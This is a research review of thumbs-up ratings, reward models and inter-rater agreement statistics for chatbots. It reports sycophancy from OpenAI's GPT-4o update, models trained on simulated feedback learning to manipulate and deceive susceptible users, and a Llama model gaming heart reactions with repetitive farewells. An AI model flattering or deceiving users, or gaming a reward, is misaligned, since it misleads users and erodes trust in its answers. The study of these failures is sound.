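To use the last model, a developer has to know roughly how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up. Morandi and Viswanathan say that the developer can get both from its own feedback data. But a surplus of thumbs-down could mean that many users are unhappy or that unhappy users are more likely to click, and the correction depends on which is true. A short survey of randomly chosen users would help the developer find out.

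The Cisco researchers also cite a real product with an approval rate of 34% and a "true quality" of 83%. The example comes from an earlier publication of their own method, so the 83% appears to be a corrected estimate rather than an independent check of the method.

Voluntary ratings can be mostly positive. Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 and found that 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The monthly rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, which could be due to better models or to changes in who clicked or what they used Claude for. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may click mainly when an answer is notably helpful or notably bad, so the share of all users who were satisfied could be higher or lower than 79.8%.

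Users type complaints more often than praise. In Nam and colleagues' data, an automated classifier found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Liu, Zhang and Choi also found that complaints were common in later turns and praise was rare. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because users often have to complain or clarify to get a better answer, but gain nothing by adding praise. A developer who counts only typed comments could therefore judge a product much more harshly than a developer who counts only thumbs.

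### What clicks predict

Despite these problems, clicks carry information about whether users will stay. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week, adjusting for how heavily they used the chatbot on the first day. When the share of thumbs-up was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 5% higher. The same increase in Love Reactions went with 8% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But people who already like a product may both give more thumbs-up and stay longer, so the figures don't show that getting more thumbs-up would keep more users.

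Thumbs ratings also tend to match what people write. Nam and colleagues had only 32 turns with both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative message, but the two agreed more often than chance would predict. They also found that developers who wrote more positive messages were slightly more likely to return (a correlation of 0.15), though this finding concerns messages rather than clicks.

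Neither result shows that people approve of correct answers. Nam and colleagues observe that a developer can be frustrated by a correct answer she doesn't understand or pleased with an answer that contains a subtle error. Users also seldom react warmly to justified refusals, so Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes gave those refusals low scores. *WildReward* (2026), a project that trains reward models on real conversations, describes users giving negative feedback after a chatbot correctly refuses a sensitive question.

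Refusals probably account for little of the negative feedback overall. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's samples, fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise. The distortion they cause may matter mostly for safety training, where refusals are common and sometimes the right answer.

Users may approve of conversations that could harm them in less visible ways. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received more thumbs-up than average.

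The rate was also above average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user had acted on the chatbot's advice, or adopted its values, and then expressed regret. A plausible explanation is that people rate answers based on what they know at the time, so someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to mark the answer down. The comparison cannot show whether the same users would have rated a more careful answer lower, because they never saw one.

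### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which users' ratings may have misdirected training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two published accounts of the update, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It lists thumbs ratings among the signals it uses to teach its models but doesn't single them out as the cause.

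In its longer account, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI says it combined the new thumbs signal with other changes, including updates to ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

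The case therefore does not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. OpenAI would have had to train the same update with and without that signal, and neither account reports such a test. Even if the two versions clearly differed, users' approval might not be the reason. If the update failed because the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, lost influence, adding a different signal might have done the same damage, even one unrelated to users' approval.

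Thumbs ratings also played a part in the decision to release. The update did well in OpenAI's usual trial with a small group of users. But if people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a trial that measures approval will miss the sycophancy that training on approval creates. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns.

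OpenAI still called thumbs ratings "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

### Training on users' approval

Researchers had warned of such problems before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive to win approval. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behave well with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average. The study was an early demonstration that training on user feedback can go badly wrong, but because its users were simulated, it cannot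 show how often this would happen in a real product.

Han and colleagues later ran the kind of comparison missing from the GPT-4o case, but with hearts instead of thumbs. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love Reactions, and randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

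| Weight on predicted Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

If one answer in 1,000 initially receives a heart, a 28% rise means about three more hearts per 10,000 answers. The model gained them by becoming noticeably more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts also led the model to add repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often gave hearts as they left, so the model had probably learned to respond as if they were leaving.

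The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to earn them, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love Reactions from real users. But the farewells earned hearts without making the answers better, so a developer who checked only the predicted number of hearts would have seen an improvement.

Reward models trained on broader criteria than thumbs ratings may be less prone to favour answers that take over a user's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best. Its picks were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers chosen at random, so it neither favoured such answers, as users' thumbs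 ratings did, nor selected against them.

Another approach is to clean up the feedback before training. *WildReward* looks for signs of approval in users' later messages and checks whether a refusal was justified before counting a complaint against it. Both steps improved its results. Liu, Zhang and Choi used the content of users' complaints. When a user asked for a missing label on a chart, for instance, a stronger model could rewrite the answer to include it, and the researchers then trained on the rewritten answers. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex tasks.

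## What agreement between raters measures

Researchers check whether people use a label in the same way by having several raters label the same answers and counting how often the labels match. They can give paid annotators the same list of answers, but a chatbot normally writes each answer for one user, and nobody else rates it. Developers therefore cannot calculate agreement from ordinary thumbs ratings.

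Some studies deliberately have evaluators rate different items so that they can cover more of them. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared texts written to rebut a claim, and no two evaluators saw the same pair, so the usual agreement coefficients could not be calculated. As one substitute, the researchers checked whether each evaluator's choices fitted a single ranking, and 83–89% of the choices did. Each evaluator was therefore fairly consistent, but the five may still have applied different standards.

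### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the labels contain no information. Suppose two raters ignore the answers and each approve 90% of them at random. On average they both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

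κ = (P(o) − P(e)) / (1 − P(e)).

P(o) is the observed agreement. P(e) is the agreement we would expect by chance if each rater kept the same approval rate but labelled at random. If the two raters' approval rates are a and b, then P(e) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no higher than chance, and a negative value means agreement lower than chance. For the two random raters, observed and chance agreement are both 82%, so kappa is 0.

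Suppose two careful raters rank 100 answers in the same order. The lenient one approves the top 90 and the strict one approves the top 50. They both approve 50 answers and both reject 10, so they agree on 60% of the answers. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 50%, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

These raters have a kappa of only 0.2, even though they agree completely about which answers are better. The lenient rater approves 40 more answers than the strict one, so their ratings must differ on at least 40 answers. With these approval rates, 0.2 is the highest kappa they could reach.

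### Longer scales and larger groups

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a mismatch as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance).

The usual "quadratic" penalty in weighted kappa is the square of the gap between two ratings, so it is 1 for a 4 and a 5, and 16 for a 1 and a 5. Suppose a strict rater rates four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient rater rates the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Percent agreement is 0% and plain kappa is −0.23. The average penalty is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.71.

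Both kinds of kappa compare two raters. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to groups:

α = 1 − D(o) / D(e).

D(o) is the average penalty between labels that different raters gave to the same item. D(e) is the average penalty between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for crowdsourced data because it can handle missing labels, unequal numbers of labels per rater and different kinds of scale.

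| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Binary labels from two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Likert ratings from two raters | weighted kappa |
| Unordered labels from three or more raters | Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's |
| Any of these scales, many raters, some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |

Rank correlations instead measure whether raters put the items in the same order. Differences in raters' thresholds don't affect them, except through the ties that a coarse scale creates. The strict and lenient raters above have a rank correlation of 1.

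### What low and high figures can show

A low agreement coefficient shows that one rater's labels cannot replace another's. A rank correlation helps show whether the raters disagree because they use different thresholds.

Having people rate the same item twice helps show how much agreement to expect between raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) examined ratings of how positive or negative words are. Workers who rated a term twice on a nine-point scale changed their rating 37% of the time. If people match their own earlier ratings only about two-thirds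 of the time, a developer shouldn't expect different people to match each other much more often.

A high kappa shows that raters applied the labels similarly to the items in the study. Their reasons may still differ, because raters with different criteria agree about answers that meet all of those criteria. Raters can also share a mistake, such as rewarding length.

Dropping disputed items raises agreement without changing the raters' standards. NVIDIA removed outlying grades and disputed pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, which would raise any agreement coefficient that researchers calculated afterwards.

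### When one label dominates

Kappa can fall sharply when most items get the same label, even if percent agreement stays the same. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which keeps the formula for kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For binary labels it uses

P(e) = 2q(1 − q),

where q is the average of the two approval rates. The table applies both coefficients to 100 answers.

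| Raters | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve 45, both reject 45, differ on 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both approve 85, both reject 5, differ on 10 (5 each way) | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Each approves 90% at random | 82% | 0 | 0.78 |
| Same ranking, one approves 90 and the other 50 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Critics of kappa object to the drop from 0.80 to 0.44. The raters differ on ten answers in both cases, so it seems wrong to call them less reliable just because most of the answers were good. Defenders reply that when nearly every answer deserves approval, agreeing to approve is easy and spotting the bad ones is hard. When both raters approve the same 85 answers, at least one of them rejects each of the other 15, but both reject only five.

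Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on difficult items. If one label dominates, it treats most items as easy and most agreement as real. This avoids the drop, but it also gives a score of 0.78 to two people who never looked at the answers. AC1 is therefore risky for thumbs ratings, since some raters may approve out of habit.

Researchers can report agreement for each label instead of relying on either coefficient. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, and both approve 85, both reject five, and they disagree on ten. Then 170 of their 180 thumbs-up match (94%), but only 10 of their 20 thumbs-down do (50%). A developer who wants to find bad answers needs the thumbs-down figure.

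The choice of coefficient can substantially change the measured agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 annotators graded search results, and one rare label had a kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found high percent agreement but moderate or low alpha for several of its categories, and attributed this to skewed labels.

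### Agreement in datasets used for AI

The most informative recent figures for AI answers come from two studies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed two preference datasets from 2024. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, also had people compare answers to 300 prompts. The table includes *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) for historical context.

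| Source | Format | Raters | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2026 (search results, not AI answers) | grades from 0 to 4 | at least three per document | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.571 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025, on MultiPref | graded comparisons | four per pair | quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025, on HelpSteer2 | comparisons derived from 1–5 ratings | three to five per pair | quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |
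| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | 1–5 ratings | two per answer | quadratic weighted kappa | 0.48 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | graded comparisons | two per pair | quadratic weighted kappa | 0.43 |
| *TaP*, 2025 | pairwise comparisons | human annotators | percent agreement | nearly 80% |
| Bansal and colleagues, 2023 (history) | pairwise comparisons with ties | one against the majority of three | percent agreement, with half credit for some ties | 62.7% |

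Percentages, kappas and alphas measure different things, so a higher number on one measure does not mean better agreement than a lower number on another. Even the weighted kappas are hard to compare with each other, because they come from different prompts and annotators. The figures do show that annotators in these datasets often disagree.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues used the individual labels from MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with 12,000. In MultiPref, annotators could call a pair a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, they scored each answer separately, and the researchers inferred preferences from the gap between the two scores. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so the researchers put them back.

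A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Different thresholds alone cannot explain why two raters score the same pair of answers in opposite orders. A coarse scale can turn a preference into a tie, but the order reverses only if the ratings are noisy or the raters disagree about which answer is better.

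The researchers studied 100 divided pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then tested the list on 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | the prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
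| Response style | verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | false claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

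In one example, the model had to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer it described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both answers reflect reasonable readings of the request. In an example about verbosity, the model had to say whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and the annotators chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

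Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the samples were small and the researchers judged the causes themselves, with moderate agreement (an alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length or layout, so finding such a difference doesn't prove that it decided the annotators' choices.

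### How reward models scored divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on both datasets, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. A reward model that reflected disagreement would give similar scores to two answers that divided the raters.

A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores did this only to a limited extent. The table shows the average gap between the answer the model favoured and the other answer.

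| Annotators' views of the pair | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Divided | 1.22 |
| Significantly preferred opposite answers | 1.34 |

When annotators disagreed most sharply, the model still favoured one answer almost as strongly as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of a single combined label did not fix this.

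The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen undivided one. The reward models that gave each answer a single score, including two large ones released by other teams, had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Reward models that predicted a range of opinions did better at detecting disagreement. One kind predicted an average and a spread for each answer, and reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another predicted how likely annotators were to give each score from 1 to 5, and reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is still much closer to guessing than to reliable detection. The first kind was as good as an ordinary reward model at predicting which answer people preferred.

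### Items, annotators or format

If disagreement came mainly from the answers themselves, raters would disagree about the same answers whichever rating method researchers used. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, half from its "helpful" part and half from its "harmless" part. Each student rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in pairs. The instructions left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations.

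Neither direct comparisons nor ratings clearly produced more agreement. Two students preferred the same answer, or both chose neither, in 59% of direct comparisons and 54% of comparisons derived from their ratings. This counts against the common belief that direct comparisons are inherently more reliable.

The students also disagreed about mostly different items in each format. The researchers called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

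The overlap shows that few items are ambiguous in every format, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Only two students judged each item, so one hasty click could make it ambiguous in one format but not the other. The researchers would have needed to repeat a format to find out how much the set of ambiguous items changes when the format stays the same. Some items also seem harder than others, since unrelated sets of this size would overlap by only a little over 0.1.

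Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the effect of changing annotators by replacing the students with small language models. The models disagreed about almost entirely different items than the students did, with an overlap below 0.07. This shows that language models, at least at the sizes tested, are poor at locating human disagreement. The experiment did not test how much would change with a different group of people or with different wording of the instructions within a format.

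### Rating and comparing the same answers

Because each student used both formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev could also check whether students agreed with themselves. A student's ratings and comparison led to the same verdict in 60% of cases and favoured opposite answers in 12%. In the remaining 28%, the student expressed a preference in one format but not the other.

Bansal and colleagues had earlier found that ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers in 14% of 500 pairs that people judged, close to the 12% among the students. They reported a total disagreement rate of about 60% because they also counted pairs with a tie in one format and a preference in the other, which made up about 45% of all pairs. They collected the two kinds of feedback independently, so some mismatches may come from different people rather than different formats.

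A tie in one format doesn't necessarily contradict a preference in the other. If a rater thinks two answers are both worth a 4 but one is slightly better, the threshold model predicts equal ratings and a clear preference. It is harder to explain cases where the two formats favor different answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people weigh qualities such as accuracy and density of information differently in the two formats, and that this matters most when the answers are close in quality.

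The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one, so the choice of training data appeared to matter much less.

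Art experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each type of painting. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement about the order to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements in each format.

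The two studies measured different things, so this does not contradict the students' results. Zhao and colleagues combined many comparisons into a ranking of 50 paintings for each expert, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev checked individual judgements. A five-point scale also leaves many of the 50 paintings tied, so ratings cannot rank them as finely. But comparisons alone did not give a score that meant the same thing across types of painting. To get one, Zhao and colleagues used the ratings that the experts agreed on.

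### Disagreement as error and as information

Developers who take an average or a majority vote treat disagreement as error. If raters see the same merit and make independent mistakes of similar size, averaging four ratings halves the typical error. Treating disagreement as error makes sense when there is a fact to get right, as when one annotator misses a false date and three others catch it. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, so this view fits some of the data.

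Averaging is less helpful when people want different things. If half the raters give a long answer a 5 and half give it a 1, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had found it mediocre. More raters would make that average more precise, but it would still hide the split. A developer who sees the split could offer a choice of length or have the model ask what the user wants.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models do worse on prompts with several good answers. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.572 when it had several. The gap was smaller on the datasets the model had trained on (0.835 against 0.691). The annotators were guessing at other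 people's views, so a real poll might give different figures.

The researchers then had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and trained a new reward model to separate the pair's scores more widely when the votes were unanimous. This raised the correlation for prompts with several good answers to 0.626. Using a language model is much cheaper than hiring ten annotators per pair, but the method relies on the variation in its votes resembling real disagreement between people.

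Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators some items again. This would help decide between the two views for a particular dataset, because disagreement that lasts probably reflects what people value. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dsouza and Kovatchev report such a test within one format, so their results cannot show how much of the disagreement lasts.

Researchers who value disagreement may still want to remove it from an evaluation. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on prompts where people largely agree, because LLM judges pick a winner even when people are divided. They used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's LLM judge always preferred the answers that complied. Removing those prompts would stop the benchmark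 from penalising cautious models, but it would also remove cases that test when a model should refuse.

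## How raters differ in their use of a scale, and how this can be corrected

A strict rater and a lenient one can rank answers in the same order and still have a low kappa. If a developer could work out how strict each rater is, it could adjust the ratings instead of treating every mismatch as a disagreement about quality. The same problem arises when several examiners mark essays, and most of the corrections below come from educational testing and survey research.

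### Habits in using a scale

Survey researchers call a habit of answering in a certain way, whatever the question, a response style. The table shows the best-known habits.

| Habit | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| Leniency or severity | gives higher or lower labels than others do to answers of the same merit |
| Extremity | mostly uses the ends of the scale |
| Centrality | mostly uses the middle |
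| Acquiescence | tends to agree with a statement whatever its content |

These habits differ between countries. Chen, Lee and Stevenson reported in 1995 that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of seven-point scales more often than Canadian and American students did, and that the Americans used the ends most. Harzing found in a 2006 study of 26 countries that people also gave more middling answers to a questionnaire in English than to one in their native language.

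The classic evidence for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, comes from Schuman and Presser's survey experiments in the United States. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. A developer could test for acquiescence in the same way by asking some raters whether an answer is good and others whether it is bad.

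National averages are a poor guide to how an individual uses a scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could predict how people in PRISM used its 100-point sliders. Only gender was reliably linked to how high people's scores were, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. A developer therefore has to learn each rater's habits from that rater's own labels.

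Raters may use mostly the two ends of a five-point scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask the kind of questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. In a pilot, they scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through the pilot, over 85% of the scores were 1 or 5, and the final study used yes-or-no labels instead.

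The researchers did the rating in this pilot, and they may have tended to use the extremes of the scale. But the questions may also have been either good or bad, with little in between. In the final study, human reviewers' questions met an average of 1.57 of the three criteria, while those from one language model, Qwen2.5-32B, met 0.05. A careful rater would give such a mixture many 1s and 5s.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for its early work on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Most raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not tell from this whether the summaries were excellent or the raters had trouble telling the upper grades apart.

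Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the problem. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate comments for hate speech and found that the models differed systematically from human raters in how severely they rated and how they used the scale.

### Baseline and stretch

A simple model captures most of these habits:

score = baseline + stretch × merit + noise.

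A rater's baseline is the score they give to an answer with no merit. Their stretch is how many points they add as merit rises from 0 to 1. In the table below, four raters agree about the merit of three answers, and their scores contain no noise.

| Rater | Baseline | Stretch | Merit 0.2 | Merit 0.5 | Merit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 20 | 60 | 32 | 50 | 68 |
| Lenient | 40 | 60 | 52 | 70 | 88 |
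| Extreme | 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Central | 40 | 20 | 44 | 50 | 56 |

The central rater has the same baseline as the lenient rater but is not lenient overall, because he scores the weakest answer higher than the typical rater does and the strongest answer lower. A baseline therefore measures leniency only when raters have the same stretch.

The model works best for long scales such as PRISM's sliders. On a five-point scale, a rater who wants to give 4.4 has to choose 4 or 5, so the threshold model fits better.

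### Separating the rater from the answers

Suppose Ann and Ben each rate 25 answers, with no answer in common. Both have a stretch of 60, meaning that their scores rise by 60 points from the bottom of the merit scale to the top. Ann's average score is 70 and Ben's is 50. Ann's baseline may be 20 points higher, or her answers may have been better by a third of the merit scale.

More ratings of the same kind would not settle this. For any number c,

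baseline + stretch × merit = (baseline + c) + stretch × (merit − c / stretch).

If we raise Ann's baseline by c and lower the merit of every answer she rated by c / stretch, the model predicts the same scores. We therefore need another fact about the answers to separate her baseline from their merit.

We can compare raters when they score some of the same answers. If Ann and Ben rate the same ten answers and Ann's scores average 20 points higher, her higher average can't be due to better answers. We can also compare them indirectly if Ann shares some answers with Carl and Carl shares others with Ben. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per answer but warn that this is not enough by itself. If one group of raters scores answers that no other group sees, we can compare its raters only with each other.

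Random assignment also works, though less precisely. If the developer assigns answers at random, Ann and Ben get sets of only roughly equal merit. If differences in merit typically move scores by 15 points (one standard deviation), the average scores of two random sets of 25 answers will typically differ by about 4 points because of merit alone, and that gap would be wrongly corrected as leniency.

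Ordinary thumbs ratings meet neither condition, because each user rates only the replies to her own prompts. A user who approves everything may be asking easy questions rather than rating leniently.

Even when every rater scores the same answers, comparing their scores shows only how lenient each rater is relative to the others. If every rater's baseline is ten points too high, the scores look the same as those typical raters would give to better answers. To find out whether the whole group is lenient, the developer needs an outside standard, such as answers that experts have already graded.

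### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest correction is to subtract a rater's own average from each score and divide by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation.

All four raters in the table above then get the same three scores: −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The correction recovers their agreement completely.

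This works because Ann and Ben rated the same answers. Suppose instead that Ann rates only answers from a strong chatbot and Ben only answers from a weak one. After standardising, each chatbot has an average of 0, so the correction erases the difference that the evaluation was meant to measure.

Standardising also treats a rater's average and spread as known, but a few ratings give only a rough estimate of either. If someone gives every answer a 4, their standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. With binary labels, a developer can instead code a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, then subtract the rater's approval rate from each label. A thumbs-up then counts for 0.8 from someone who approves 20% of answers, 0.1 from someone who approves 90%, and 0 from someone who approves everything.

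### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers often ask people to rate something nobody else can rate, such as their own health. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed having every respondent also rate the same set of anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, on the scale they use for themselves.

King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for about seventy years. Respondents also rated vignettes about people with varying amounts of influence, including one who could not vote and suffered in silence. When King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes, Mexican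 respondents ranked higher than Chinese respondents.

A developer could give all raters the same few calibration answers. Suppose that two raters both give a new answer a 3.

| Rater | Weak calibration answer | Strong calibration answer | New answer | Position of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 4 | 3 | between the two |
| Eli | 1 | 3 | 3 | level with the strong one |

The two 3s express different opinions, and the developer can see this without assuming that the gaps between points on the scale are equal.

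King and colleagues' method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for what the study is meant to measure. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level of health, influence or merit in a given vignette, apart from random error.

Tests of anchoring vignettes have given mixed results. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) used data on older people in England, whose ratings of their own memory and mobility could be compared with more objective measures. They rejected vignette equivalence for both, because the gap people saw between two vignettes varied with personal characteristics. Their stricter test also rejected response consistency for both, but a weaker test did not reject it for memory. Van Soest and colleagues (2011) found more support for the method when they compared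 Irish students' ratings of their own drinking with the amount they reported drinking.

For AI answers, response consistency would fail if raters recognised the calibration answers and took more care over them. Vignette equivalence would fail if raters used different criteria. A curt but accurate calibration answer would then look strong to some raters and weak to others, and using it to align their scales would introduce an error. The developer can look for differences in criteria by including several calibration answers and checking whether raters rank them in the same order.

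### Models of rater severity

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate how able test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In the version for ratings, the AI answer takes the place of the test-taker, and the model also estimates the severity of each rater. The most common choice is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it separately to people and language models who rated summaries from 1 to 5, using the formula

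log( P(c + 1) / P(c) ) = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c).

P(c) is the probability that the rater gives score c, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of the next score up. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the summary
- ρ, the severity of the rater
- δ, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, such as coherence
- τ(c), the difficulty of the step from score c to the next one.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.3. For a rater of average severity (0), the right side of the equation is 1, and the odds of a 4 over a 3 are about 2.7 to 1. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right side is 0, and the two scores are equally likely.

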